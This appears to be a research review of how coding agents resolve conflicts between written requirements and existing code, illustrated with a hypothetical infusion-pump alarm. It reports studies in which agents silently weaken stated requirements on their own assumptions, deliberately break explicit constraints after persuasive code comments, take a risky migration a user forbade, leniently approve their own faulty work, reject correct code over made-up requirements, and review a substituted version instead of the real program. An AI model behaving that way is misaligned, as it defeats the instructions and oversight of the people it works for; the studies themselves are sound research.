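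The nearest test is in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026), which set written procedures in skill files against saved user preferences rather than code. It covered 52 scenarios and three open-weight models. In one condition, a directive at the top of the context gave the procedures "absolute and total precedence". With this directive, GPT-OSS-20B followed the procedure in 90% to 100% of decided runs, depending on the kind of conflict, and Llama-3.3-70B in 83% to 97%. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, followed it in only 41% of conflicts about facts and 36% of those about working steps, no better than without the directive.

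The directive had side effects on GPT-OSS-20B. When the procedure required a risky action that a saved preference forbade, such as migrating a database without approval, the model followed the procedure in 90% of runs, up from 28% before the directive was added. The directive did not mention safety or permissions. The model also stopped to ask the user less often, in 11 of 53 written replies compared with 31 of 79 before.

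A blanket order to always follow the specification could have similar effects on the pump. If clinicians need the alarm within 5 seconds, or nurses have good reasons for the 30, the team wants the agent to mention the discrepancy, not silently build to 10. Unlike Pandey's directive, Xu and Wu's sentence required agents to report conflicts, and they reported the ones they found in all 160 runs that used it. A sentence that reverses theirs should probably keep the reporting requirement unchanged.

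## When does existing code override what was asked for?

In the experiments where agents followed a written rule over existing code, the rule always covered the disputed point. Most task descriptions leave more unspecified. ALM-7 sets a limit of 10 seconds but does not define how the pump should recognise a blocked line or what the timer should do if the pressure drops briefly. An agent needs those details, and the old alarm module contains all of them.

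Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, measured what happens when the surrounding code gets such a detail wrong. They gave agents the same task in two versions of a repository that differed only in the security of similar code nearby. A run succeeded if the new code worked and contained none of the vulnerabilities they tested for. If S(R⁺) is the success rate where the related code is secure, and S(R⁻) the rate where it is insecure, then

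gap = S(R⁺) − S(R⁻)

The task, the instructions and the tests are identical in both versions, so the related code must account for any gap beyond chance.

### The same task beside safe and unsafe code

In 96 of the tasks (24 applications in each of four programming frameworks), the agent built a new web application in a folder beside up to five finished ones. The new application did not depend on the finished ones, and the prompt did not mention them. For each finished application, the researchers prepared patches that removed particular vulnerabilities, such as one that lets an attacker read files outside the intended folder, so they could make it secure or insecure without changing what it did. Automated attacks then tested the new application.

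Averaged across GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, insecure neighbours lowered the success rate by 3.4 percentage points compared with a project that had no neighbours, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4, a gap of 7.8 points.

The other experiment used 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. The researchers removed code from places where a memory-safety bug had once let the program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. They then asked the agent to rewrite the code from a short description of what it should do, which left out the safeguard that would prevent the bug. Here the average gap across five agents was 35.4 points, and every agent's gap was at least 25. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of runs with secure code nearby and in 42% with insecure code nearby.

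One pair came from OpenSC, a library for smart cards. The agent had to build a file path by adding a two-byte identifier to an existing path, and the file for another type of card contained almost the same routine. In the secure version, that routine first checked whether the path had room for two more bytes. The insecure version lacked this check. GPT-5.6 Sol copied the routine in both cases, so its code for the insecure version also lacked the check, and the researchers' test input crashed the program.

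The 35.4-point gap comes from tasks where the agent has closely similar code to copy. Of 804 bugs that developers had fixed within a single function, 253 had similar code elsewhere in the repository, and the 20 pairs came from a sample of those. The researchers also edited the similar code so that it was all secure or all insecure, whereas real repositories often mix the two. The results don't show how much of the gap is harm from bad examples and how much is help from good ones, because every version of these tasks included related code. Still, a pump with nine alarm functions that all wait 30 seconds gives the agent this kind of close and consistent example.

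### Fitting in and being careful

Teams often ask agents to match the existing code. When Sun and colleagues added a sentence telling the agent to follow the repository's structure and code style, the gaps in the C and C++ tasks widened to between 39 and 55 points. The agents evidently also left out safety checks that the existing code lacked, although they could reasonably have taken "code style" to mean only naming and layout.

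Warning agents about existing code had the opposite effect. Some agents were told, "Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it." Others got a general reminder to follow security best practices. Gaps of 11 to 32 points remained with either sentence. In the web tasks, secure neighbours also helped less with the warning than with the instruction to follow house style. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general, without getting much better at telling good examples from bad ones.

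Exposure to bad code doesn't seem to make agents careless in general. When the neighbouring code had only types of vulnerabilities that didn't apply to the new application, the effects were small and inconsistent. The agents were copying existing solutions to the problem they were working on.

The researchers also asked three of the agents about the vulnerable C and C++ code they had written, using a separate copy of the conversation for each question. When asked whether the code contained any bugs, the agents identified the specific flaw in an average of 69.9% of cases. When asked why they had written the code that way, they cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere 76.5% of the time. Explanations given afterwards may not identify the real cause, but these agree with the experiment, in which changing the other code changed the result.

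Without such a question, agents rarely warned anyone. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in the final reply for 11.8% of its vulnerable implementations and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%, while the other three agents never did. Claude Code reported nearly every conflict in Xu and Wu's experiment, but there the agent had two statements that visibly disagreed. In the C and C++ tasks, only the existing code addressed the point, so the agents had no contradiction to report.

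### Which code agents copy

Zhu and colleagues studied imitation of existing code by asking agents to add a function to a small web service for managing tasks and projects. The agents had to make choices with two acceptable answers, such as whether to return an identifier as a number or as text, and hidden tests accepted both. With no comparable functions in the repository, four agents made the same choices in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing functions did the opposite, the agents followed them, also in 359 of 360 runs.

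The location of the examples mattered more than their number. The new function dealt with tasks, and when the three existing task functions used one form and the three project functions used the other, agents followed the task functions in about 96% of runs. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a single example in 11 of 15 runs when it was in the function that listed tasks, but in no runs did it follow two examples in the other task functions.

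The prompt in these runs told agents to follow the existing code's conventions, so the percentages show how agents carry out that request, not how often they imitate code unprompted. Mohammadi and colleagues found much weaker imitation when agents had no written standard. Sun and colleagues' default prompt did not mention existing code either, but the code still had a large effect where the agent had a near-copy of the required routine to work from. How much agents imitate probably depends on how closely the old code matches the new job, and the match is about as close as it can be when the request is to port an alarm module.

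### Requirements that agents read and then weaken

An agent can also abandon a stated requirement when no existing code contradicts it. Wang and Zhang call this specification satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. Their definition has three conditions:

1. The agent considers a choice that meets the requirement as the task description states it.
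2. It then commits to another choice it has considered, one that does not meet the requirement.
3. It accepts this second choice because, on assumptions of its own, the choice does meet the requirement.

The third condition separates satisficing from knowingly cutting a corner. In the record-repair task, from the Python library cattrs, DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped its first plan because a failed field with no new data would have lost its original error message. The task did not require keeping that message, but the agent merged all the old and new data to keep it. It then interpreted "preserving structured fields" to mean that those fields would still exist, even if their values changed.

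Wang and Zhang sort the agents' reasons into four kinds. The table shows how often two models reported each kind across 113 tasks, with an invented example from the pump.

| Reason | How it might sound on the pump | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement can be read another way | The 10 seconds start once the pump has confirmed the blockage | 36 | 77 |
| Some cases will not arise | Nobody runs this pump on battery, so the slower battery mode doesn't matter | 22 | 95 |
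| A weaker version is good enough | 12 seconds is close to 10 | 19 | 32 |
| Another requirement conflicts with it | False alarms must be rare, so a longer wait is justified | 13 | 23 |

Existing code is not among the four reasons, and the conflict in the last row is between two requirements, not between a requirement and the code. This is only weak evidence that existing code has no influence, because the classification had no category for it and the tasks were not designed to contain such conflicts. An agent could easily justify keeping the 30 seconds with the first reason or the last.

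Wang and Zhang's remedy, SATISFIX, intervenes just before the agent writes code. The agent receives a message, written as if from the task's maintainers, saying that they may revise the description. The message asks where the agent has concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, and why. The agent can then report a departure from the description without calling it a mistake. The next message says that the maintainers did not send the first one and that the task stands as written. The agent lists alternatives to each choice it reported, checks them against the description and finishes the job. On the cattrs task, DeepSeek V4 Flash returned to its original plan and also found a way to keep the error message. Its code passed all 69 tests.

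On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, SATISFIX raised GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate from 44.25% to 50.22%, averaged over four runs. Self-Refine, an older method in which the model criticises and revises its own work, reached 46.24% at more than twice the cost. In a single run, the rate was 49.6% with the fictional maintainers and 43.4% without them, when the agent only had to say whether it had departed from the task. The lower rate was the same as with no intervention. The two versions differ by seven tasks, so the maintainer framing may matter less than the percentages suggest.

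The method has limits that would matter on the pump. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 44.4% of the tasks in which it reconsidered three or more such departures, compared with 54.2% without the method. An agent that has never opened ALM-7 would also have no departure to report.

### Comments that argue against the instructions

Comments in existing code can include arguments for a particular choice. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such arguments could eventually lead an agent to break an explicit instruction. They put a constraint in AGENTS.md, which their agent software loaded into the system prompt, and gave the agent 12 programming requests in a row. In some runs, the code contained comments with arguments for doing the opposite.

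One constraint required the agent to send user records to an analytics system without anonymising them, under an agreement that permitted this. Comments in the code ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a mandatory notice that outside auditors had found a critical privacy violation. GPT-5 mini followed the constraint when the comments were absent and broke it almost every time when they were present. Another constraint required the agent to save time by relying on an earlier login check. With comments in favour of security, GPT-5 mini broke this constraint more often as the session went on, and by the ninth request it did so in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke the login constraint, though comments did make it more likely to break the privacy one.

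The models often stopped following an instruction to put convenience or speed first when code comments favoured privacy or security. Comments favouring the opposite had little effect, except that Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes stopped following an instruction to protect privacy when comments favoured more useful data. All three are small models from the second half of 2025, and current agents may behave differently.

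Some of these violations may also not have been errors. A notice from the legal department may be newer than the instruction file, and a careful programmer who found one would stop and ask. The researchers scored the code mainly with text patterns, but they also used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to look for violations that the agent had explicitly planned. On the login constraint, it found that GPT-5 mini was planning its violations in every run by the ninth request, so those violations were deliberate.

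This experiment set one piece of writing against another, and the existing code's behaviour did not favour either side, so the result is poor evidence that agents prefer old code to instructions. But a comment in the pump's old code could still sway an agent. Suppose the old function carries the comment "Keep at 30 s. Shorter waits caused so many false alarms that nurses ignored the pump." That comment presents the longer wait as safer, and safety arguments influenced these models most.

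### What the instruction leaves unsaid

Agents tend to follow an instruction on the points it settles and existing code on the rest. This would explain why they followed outdated written rules over working code, yet copied insecure code that most of them could recognise as insecure. The conventions in the stale-file experiments covered the choice that the researchers scored. Sun and colleagues' descriptions did not mention the missing check, so whether the new code had one depended on the nearest similar routine.

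The best support comes from another part of Zhu and colleagues' study, because it varied the instruction while keeping the code the same. All six existing functions used one form, and the researchers wanted the agents to use the other. They tested two agents on two such choices of form.

| What the task added | Runs that worked and used the wanted form |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 60 |
| A code example of the wanted form | 38 of 60 |
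| A written rule that took precedence over existing code | 59 of 60 |
| Both the rule and the example | 60 of 60 |

In a separate test, the rule worked in all 60 runs when it was in the instruction file. In four open-source repositories, adding a rule to that file raised successful runs from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

Existing code came closest to overriding a request in the runs where the task specified the format only by example. The example showed identifiers as text, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned them as numbers in all 15 runs, as the existing functions did. GPT-6 Sol followed the example every time. An example doesn't make clear whether its format is required, so Sonnet may have treated it as one more piece of code, outnumbered six to one.

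*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) offers less direct support. It tested agents in a simulation where they managed a budget and stocks. GPT-5-Mini sometimes strayed from its goal when the system prompt left unclear whether it had to spend the whole budget, but not when the prompt made this requirement explicit. The clearer wording made little difference for most of the other models.

Zhu and colleagues' rule is close to the sentence the pump maker needs, but it both named the wanted form and gave that instruction precedence over the existing functions. No condition tested naming the form alone. ALM-7 gives a number but no instruction about old code, so the 59 of 60 may overstate how well ALM-7 would work by itself. The rule was also in the task itself, not in a separate document, and no old test failed when an agent obeyed it.

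Some findings fit the explanation less well. In an example from *SpecPath* (2026), a user first asked for the old behaviour and then explicitly replaced that request. The agent kept the old behaviour despite the clear final instruction, though the earlier request may have misled it more than the code did. Voria and colleagues found many explicit instructions that agents never followed in real projects. Their scripts checked whole files and not just the agent's changes, so old code may have caused some of the apparent violations, but probably not all. Wang and Zhang's agents also weakened stated requirements. At most, then, the explanation covers how much authority agents give to instructions relative to code, and agents may still fail to carry out instructions they have read.

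The security reminder is harder to explain this way. "Follow best practices for security" is a written instruction, and copying code that lacks a necessary check violates it. Yet with that reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 100% of runs beside secure code and only 68% beside insecure code. One could plausibly reply that the check was still unsaid because the reminder never named it, but that reply could excuse almost any failure, since an instruction can always be more specific.

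A fair test of the explanation would add a sentence stating the missing check to each of Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks. In the OpenSC task, it could say that the function must return an error if the path has no room for two more bytes. The explanation would gain substantial support if the gap between secure and insecure neighbours then nearly vanished. If the gap stayed near 35 points, agents would be copying code against an explicit requirement, and the explanation would be wrong. Sun and colleagues did not run this test. A second test would repeat Zhu and colleagues' experiment with a rule that names the wanted form but does not say that the rule takes precedence.

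If the explanation is right, the details that ALM-7 leaves out may pose a greater risk than the number 10. Suppose the old module restarts its timer whenever a single pressure reading falls below the threshold. An agent could change 30 to 10, copy the restart logic and pass a new test that simulates a steady blockage. In a patient's line, where the pressure fluctuates, the timer could keep starting over and the alarm might never sound. A reviewer who checked only the number would miss this. Before the agent writes any code, the team could ask it to list each behaviour that it plans to copy from the old module and that no requirement mentions.

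## Can a model tell which source is wrong?

Such a list is only as good as the agent's comparison of the two sources. For the pump, the agent has to notice that ALM-7 and the old function conflict, work out whether the requirement, the function or both are wrong, choose which one to follow, and write code that follows it. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. Claude Code named the conflict in nearly all of Xu and Wu's runs but still mostly followed the outdated file.

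An agent that has been told the specification is binding can implement the specification's value of 10 without knowing which number is right. Without such an instruction, it has to judge the sources on their merits.

### Faults planted in documentation and in code

TRACE, an approach developed by Ulfat and colleagues, tests whether a model can tell which source is wrong, using 456 bundles from 25 Java systems. Each bundle holds a method, its signature (name, inputs and type of result), its documentation comment, and the opening lines of a test without the expected result. The researchers made six altered versions of most bundles. Some lacked part of the documentation. The others had a fault in the documentation, a fault in the code, or a contradiction made by changing one or both. The faults ranged from blatant contradictions to differences in rare cases.

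The researchers then asked seven models to report any conflicts, rank the four sources by reliability and state their confidence, and told them not to favour the documentation or the code by default. This produced 22,339 valid responses.

Depending on the model, the models detected 67% to 94% of the documentation faults and 50% to 91% of the contradictions. The detection rate for contradictions was 21 to 43 percentage points lower when the researchers changed only the code than when they changed both sources.

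Some of these detections reflect a general tendency to report conflicts. The models also reported conflicts in unaltered bundles, at rates from 6% for GPT-4o to 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In all seven models, detection exceeded this false-alarm rate by more for documentation faults (55 to 77 percentage points) than for code faults (14 to 43 points).

The difference is surprising because the model sees both the code and the prose, whichever one the researchers edited. Perhaps a wrong operator in 40 lines of code is harder to notice than a false sentence beside the method's name. The planted code faults may also have been harder to detect, since "subtle" faults in code and in prose need not be equally difficult. Suppose the pump's old function doesn't contain the number 30, but counts six pressure readings taken five seconds apart. To notice the conflict with ALM-7, a model would have to find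 the six and the five and multiply them.

A correct description of what code should do can also lead a model to miss a bug in it. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had agents review past changes to real projects in which people had later confirmed a bug. In one change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a condition in the code was wrong, but the comment beside it and the description of the change both stated the intended behaviour. Every model endorsed the condition, apparently taking the stated intention as evidence of what the code did.

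### Ranking the sources

Once a model notices a conflict, it should trust the faulty source less. Ulfat and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, Kendall's τ_b, which is positive if a model tends to rank the faulty source lower and zero if its ranking is unrelated to the fault. For faulty documentation, τ_b reached 0.33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.30 for Claude Opus 4.6. For faulty code, no model exceeded 0.10.

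Opus 4.6 also often recognised a contradiction but named only the documentation as affected. An agent that does this might notice that 10 and 30 conflict and then propose changing ALM-7 to 30.

The low correlations don't prove poor judgement, however, because a bundle may not contain the answer. A source counted as faulty if the researchers had edited it. A model can weigh the method's name, the start of the test and general plausibility, but sometimes none of these favours either side. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a TypeScript project. According to its documentation, a function returned the highest index plus one, but the code returned only the highest index. Xu, Wahab and colleagues argue that nobody can tell which is wrong without detailed knowledge of the project.

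Six of the seven models in TRACE reported about the same confidence when they missed a contradiction as when they caught one, so their confidence would do little to help a team decide which cases to send to a person. Only DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale showed a large difference.

These models therefore did worst on the case that the pump is most likely to present, where the requirement is correct and the function is faulty. They were least likely to notice the conflict, and they barely lowered their trust in the code when it was at fault. If a similar agent reported that the old module matched its requirements, that would be weak evidence that it did. The agent would also have to find ALM-7 first, whereas TRACE put the documentation and the code side by side. If the agent were told that requirements prevail, it wouldn't have to decide which source to trust, but it would still have to notice the conflict.

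### What newer models find

Models newer than those in TRACE find more bugs. In Yang and colleagues' reviews of open-source projects, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 47.7% of the known bugs in its first five comments, and Claude Opus 5, released five months later, identified 71.9%. Current models therefore probably have higher detection rates than TRACE reports, but nobody seems to have checked whether the gap between documentation and code has closed.

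In the reviews, agents usually found the right file but often failed to diagnose the bug. Across six leading models, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but correctly diagnosed the bug in only 56.2%. Opus 5 diagnosed the bug correctly in 75% of runs, but in one case it assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. The odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the change itself as for bugs that required project knowledge, other files or a run of the program. A conflict with a requirement in a separate document belongs to the harder group.

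Every task in that benchmark contained a bug, so the 71.9% doesn't show how often an agent would reject good code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured both how often models accept wrong code and how often they reject correct code in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, judge finished implementations of written requests. Each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request.

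On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of them accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. No reviewer both rejected the wrong version and accepted the right one in more than 19% of the pairs.

These cases were unusually hard, because an agent had already submitted each wrong implementation as finished. Reviewers would do better on a sample that included careless mistakes. But the pump case is hard in the same way, since the agent submits a module that passes the old test. Stricter review doesn't solve the problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes models that reject correct code for violating requirements they have made up.

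In all these experiments, the researchers asked the model for a judgement, but an agent in the middle of a task usually has to notice a problem unprompted. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents build features in stages on top of their own work. After a stage failed, the agents missed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed.

### A model reviewing its own port

A team might ask the agent that ported the alarm module to check its own work. *Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026) tested self-review on short functions that models had translated from Python 2 to Python 3. The old code was the authority, and each translation had to return exactly the same results.

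Of the 60 functions, 20 contained semantic traps, which are expressions that can give different results in the two versions without causing an error. Another 20 used syntax or library calls that Python 3 changed more obviously, and the remaining 20 were controls that needed no modernization. Eleven models translated every function under three differently worded prompts, for a total of 1,980 calls.

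Integer division is the clearest trap when porting Python 2 code to Python 3. In Python 2, `5 / 2` gives 2, because dividing one whole number by another rounds the result down. In Python 3, the same expression gives 2.5, so the model has to write `5 // 2` to preserve the old behaviour. If it copies the line unchanged, the new program runs without an error but returns a different number.

The difference is harder to see with `4 / 2`, which gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.0 in Python 3. Python treats these as equal, so an ordinary comparison passes, but a program that uses 2.0 as a list index will crash. Reddy and colleagues therefore compared the type of each result as well as its value.

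By this measure, the translation changed the function's behaviour in 39.7% of attempts on semantic traps, compared with 7.0% on the controls. Under ordinary equality, the first figure would have been about 26.7%. A more insistent prompt, which described the old behaviour as a contract that other programs relied on, didn't help. Behaviour changed in about 32% of all translations with that prompt, compared with about 19% with a direct instruction to preserve it.

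Each model then received the old function and its own translation, without being told who had written the translation, and judged whether the two behaved the same. Of the 262 faulty translations of semantic traps, the models endorsed 83, or 31.7%. The rate ranged from 0% for six of the models to 100% for one. In one reply, that last model correctly explained that `/` rounds down in Python 2 and doesn't in Python 3, but then concluded that nothing had changed, since "the candidate code uses the same division operator".

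The rates of 0% are weak evidence, because a model that answered "no" every time would also score 0%. Two of the six had also changed the results of 28% and 38% of the controls, which were as simple as adding two numbers. Their replies may have been broken in some other way, perhaps by the limit of 700 tokens (word fragments) per reply, which would make the code easy to reject.

All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, and several were small even for that time, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The functions were also at most ten lines long, so they were easier than a real module. How well self-review works probably still depends heavily on the model. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), reviewing its own drafts helped GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7, possibly because Opus had already caught most of what a second look could find.

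Current models can also review their own work leniently, even when they aren't told who wrote it. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, three GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but 37% to 52% of those by other models. A different model would therefore be a better reviewer for the pump, but still not a dependable one.

### Checking by running the code

A reviewer that only reads code has to predict what it does. Running the code answers that question directly. CASCADE, a tool by Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, uses this to look for conflicts between a method and its documentation:

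1. A model lists the behaviours that the documentation describes and writes a test for each.
2. The tool runs these tests on the existing code. If they all pass, it reports nothing.
3. If any test fails, a model writes a new version of the method from the documentation, without seeing the old body, and the tool runs the same tests on that version.
4. The tool reports a conflict only if at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the new, and no test does the reverse.

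The new version is there to catch bad tests. Suppose a model misreads ALM-7 and writes a test that requires the alarm to stop within 10 seconds. The old function fails this test, but a new function written from ALM-7 would probably fail it too, so the tool would ignore the result. A test that simulates a blockage and expects an alarm within 10 seconds should fail on the old function and pass on the new one. (Had the model taken its expected results from the old function, the test would have expected 30.)

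DocPrism filters a model's findings without running any code. When Xu and colleagues asked a model to list inconsistencies without this filter, it flagged more than 90% of functions, often because the code contained details that the documentation left out. Documentation normally leaves out details, so most of these reports were useless. DocPrism has the model fill in a form with separate fields for promised behaviour that the code lacks, direct contradictions and undocumented details. An ordinary program then deletes the undocumented details. This reduced the share of flagged functions to 17%.

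A conflict detector's precision is the share of its reports that are right, and its recall is the share of real conflicts that it reports.

| Method | Runs the code | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question to GPT-4.1 mini, in four versions | No | 53–59% | 29–67% |
| CASCADE, tests on the old code only | Yes | 60% | 59% |
| CASCADE, complete | Yes | 88% | 21% |
| DocPrism | No | 63% | 71% |

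Only the top three rows can be compared with each other, because they use the same 142 Java methods, half of which have a conflict. Running tests on the old code alone did little better than asking a question. Most of the gain in precision came from the second implementation, but using it meant missing nearly four in five conflicts.

Real projects contain far fewer conflicts than this test set. When one method in ten had a conflict, CASCADE's precision fell to 39%, while the plain questions had a precision of 10% to 20%. DocPrism's 63% precision was measured on 1,991 functions from 20 projects, and at least 11% of those functions had a conflict, so DocPrism may well be more precise in practice. However, the two tools used different models and definitions, and people judged DocPrism's reports after reading its explanations. DocPrism's recall was measured on a separate set of 52 functions,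 which had so few conflicts that a single one changes the recall by more than ten percentage points.

The figures don't establish that running code works better than careful filtering, but they do suggest which mistakes it prevents. About 35% of DocPrism's false alarms arose because the function under review called another function whose behavior the model didn't know. A test could prevent these mistakes because it runs the called functions too.

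In one of CASCADE's examples, a Java method's documentation said a comparison ignored case, but the comparison, several calls further down, was case-sensitive. GPT-4.1 mini usually found no inconsistency when it read the documentation and the code. A test that checks whether "HELLO World!" starts with "hell" reveals it. Similarly, a simulated blockage would reveal a 30-second wait on the pump, however the old function produced it.

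### When running code does not help

Agents can already run code, but they rarely do so in a review. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, running code accounted for 8% of the agents' turns. When agents do run code, it may be the wrong program. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) gave a coding agent 300 short programs to judge and let it run them. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that version. It accepted no faulty programs but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones.

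Running code also doesn't show a model what the correct result should be. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers wrote and ran tests in 94% to 98% of their reviews, but were still right only 53% of the time. In a related experiment, four models wrote tests from the specification alone, and the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of these test suites. A model that misunderstands a requirement will write a test with the same misunderstanding. CASCADE also has this weakness. Its two false alarms on the balanced set occurred because the tests and the new code shared a wrong guess about something the documentation left unclear.

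A reliable verdict from outside helps more, even if it is very short. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the agent's earlier work, and checked every result with hidden tests. With no feedback, the agents completed 51% of the chains. They completed 59% when, after each failure, they were told that verification had failed and given one chance to repair the work. Many mistakes remained, because an agent that knows something is wrong must still find out what. For two models studied more closely, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. On the pump, "the alarm started at 30 seconds, ALM-7 allows 10" would be far more useful than "verification failed".

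Even that message would not identify the faulty source. CASCADE's benchmark contained only cases in which the documentation was wrong, but on live projects the same procedure also exposed faulty code. One example was a C# function that was supposed to return a random number in a given range but crashed near the top of it. In both kinds of case, the tool reported a failed test, and people had to decide whether to correct the documentation or the code. *LM2Alloy* (2026) explores a variant in which a model writes one formal specification from the documents and another from the code. A mismatch may mean that the documents and code have drifted apart, but it doesn't show which is wrong either.

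## When should the old code be the authority?

If neither a model nor a test can show which source is wrong, a team needs a rule for which one to follow. The pump maker can follow its approved requirement, but many owners of old systems have nothing like it, and their code may be the best available account of what the software has to do.

### What only the code records

In 2025 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, identified the 11 federal systems most in need of modernization. Eight used outdated languages. Both of the Treasury's systems on the list run on COBOL and assembly language, which fewer and fewer people can maintain. When those people retire, the reasons for code still in production may be lost.

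A line of old code can be a rule that the business depends on. *AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) describes a translated telecom program that compiled without errors but had lost an exemption for suspended accounts. The exemption had been in production for fifteen years.

Other software can also come to depend on accidental behavior. Suppose a bug makes the old pump send every alarm message twice, and the makers of a hospital monitoring station took the first copy for a test signal and programmed the station to ignore it. A new pump that correctly sends one message would never raise an alarm at the station. An agent can search its own repository for callers, but the station's code is in another company's product. A chat assistant sees even less code when a developer pastes in a single file. *When Modernization Breaks Working Code* (2026) studies this situation for old PHP programs.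 Because the assistant can't see the callers, the study runs 630 hidden checks and compares the modernized files with the unchanged originals. Developers can leave working code alone, so a modernized version should do no worse than the original.

*Uncovering Business Logic Bugs via Semantics-Driven Unit Test Generation* (2026) reports that requirements documents in long-lived projects are often written at one point and then change much more slowly than the code. But it also found that many serious bugs can't be detected from the source code alone, because only the requirements document records what the business intended. A document that is out of date on some parts of the system can therefore still be the only evidence of a bug in another part.

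Long use is better evidence that code does what people want when they would notice and report its errors. If a payroll program underpays people, they complain, so a calculation that has run every month for twenty years is probably what the employer wants. A pump alarm that starts 20 seconds late may never lead to a complaint that anyone traces to the software, so the 30-second wait could have been in use for years without anyone having really accepted it.

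### What a characterization test can establish

A team that wants to keep old behaviour can record it in characterization tests, which take their expected results from the old code. Fawcett (*Rebuild Dossier*, 2026) traces the practice to a 2004 book by Michael Feathers. *RefAgent* (2025) automates it for agents that restructure Java programs. Before the agents change anything, the test generator EvoSuite writes tests from the original program. If the restructured program fails any of them, the failing tests go back to the agent that writes the code.

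Migration projects apply the same idea to whole programs. *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (2026) treats the COBOL code as ground truth because such projects often lack both documentation and test data. It generates synthetic end-to-end test cases and checks the new Java program against a stand-in for the old one.

Let f be the old program, g the new one, r(x) the result that the requirements call for on input x, and T the set of inputs in the tests. If every characterization test passes, then

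g(x) = f(x) for every x in T.

This doesn't cover inputs outside T. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) says that a discrepancy refutes equivalence for the case observed, while finding none in a finite run is much weaker evidence for equivalence. The equation also doesn't include r. On any input where f(x) differs from r(x), a passing test guarantees that the new program is wrong too.

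*Managing the Stochastic* (2025) tries to limit the first weakness by requiring tests to cover a set share of the code's lines and branches, plus its critical paths, before an agent may change it. Code that is hard to cover is often dead, handles an impossible error or depends on the timing of parallel processes, so a person has to review it. In the pump example, a recording made during a steady blockage would never run the branch that restarts the timer when the pressure dips, but a coverage check would at least show that the branch had not been run.

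A recording can also include artifacts of how the old program was measured. Fawcett reports two rebuilt applications in which a test captured such an artifact and the agent reproduced it in the new program. Two cases are too few to show how common this mistake is, but if a pump's test rig reads the pressure only every five seconds, for example, an agent could build that interval into the new program.

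The old 30-second test is worth keeping if the team labels it as a record of the old pump and doesn't require the new one to pass it. Merging recorded tests without such a check can preserve faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) found that generated tests locked in 8.4% to 16.9% of planted faults and revealed only 2.4% to 4.8%.

### Porting straight from the code

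A team that treats the old code as the authority still needs an agent that can carry its rules over to the new code. Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) tested this in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, using a commercial system for managing shopping malls that had been in production for more than two decades. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, moved 12 features from Visual Basic 6 to C#. It could read the old source but not edit it, and it got one attempt at each feature with no human feedback.

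The engineer who maintains the system had manually listed 160 business rules and 171 database operations from the old code. He then looked for the same rules in the new code and compared what both versions wrote to the database. Average equivalence was 92% for simple features, 81% for medium ones and 47% for complex ones, or 70% overall. The 47% comes from only two features, and a second attempt with feedback would probably have improved it. Still, undocumented rules tend to accumulate in complex features, so the agent did worst where the old code was most valuable. Reddy and colleagues found that models changed the behaviour of even very short functions when told to preserve it.

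### Writing the specification down first

Agents can describe what the old system does before any agent writes new code, so that people can inspect the description. *Reversa* (Macedo and Costa, 2026) divides this work among several agents, which map the repository, analyse its modules, extract rules and write a specification for each unit. A reviewing agent then checks the weaker claims against the source code.

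Reversa's most useful feature is that it marks uncertainty by labeling each claim as confirmed, inferred or a gap. A confirmed claim has direct evidence in the code or in another artifact that someone can check. An inferred claim rests on names or recurring patterns. A gap is something the agents couldn't determine safely, so it becomes a question for a person.

Macedo and Costa tried Reversa on a small teaching program, a cash machine written in COBOL, which they were rebuilding in Go. It produced 517 claims, of which 490 were confirmed, 24 inferred and 3 gaps. Counting an inferred claim as half gives a confidence index of

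(490 + 0.5 × 24) / 517 = 97.1%.

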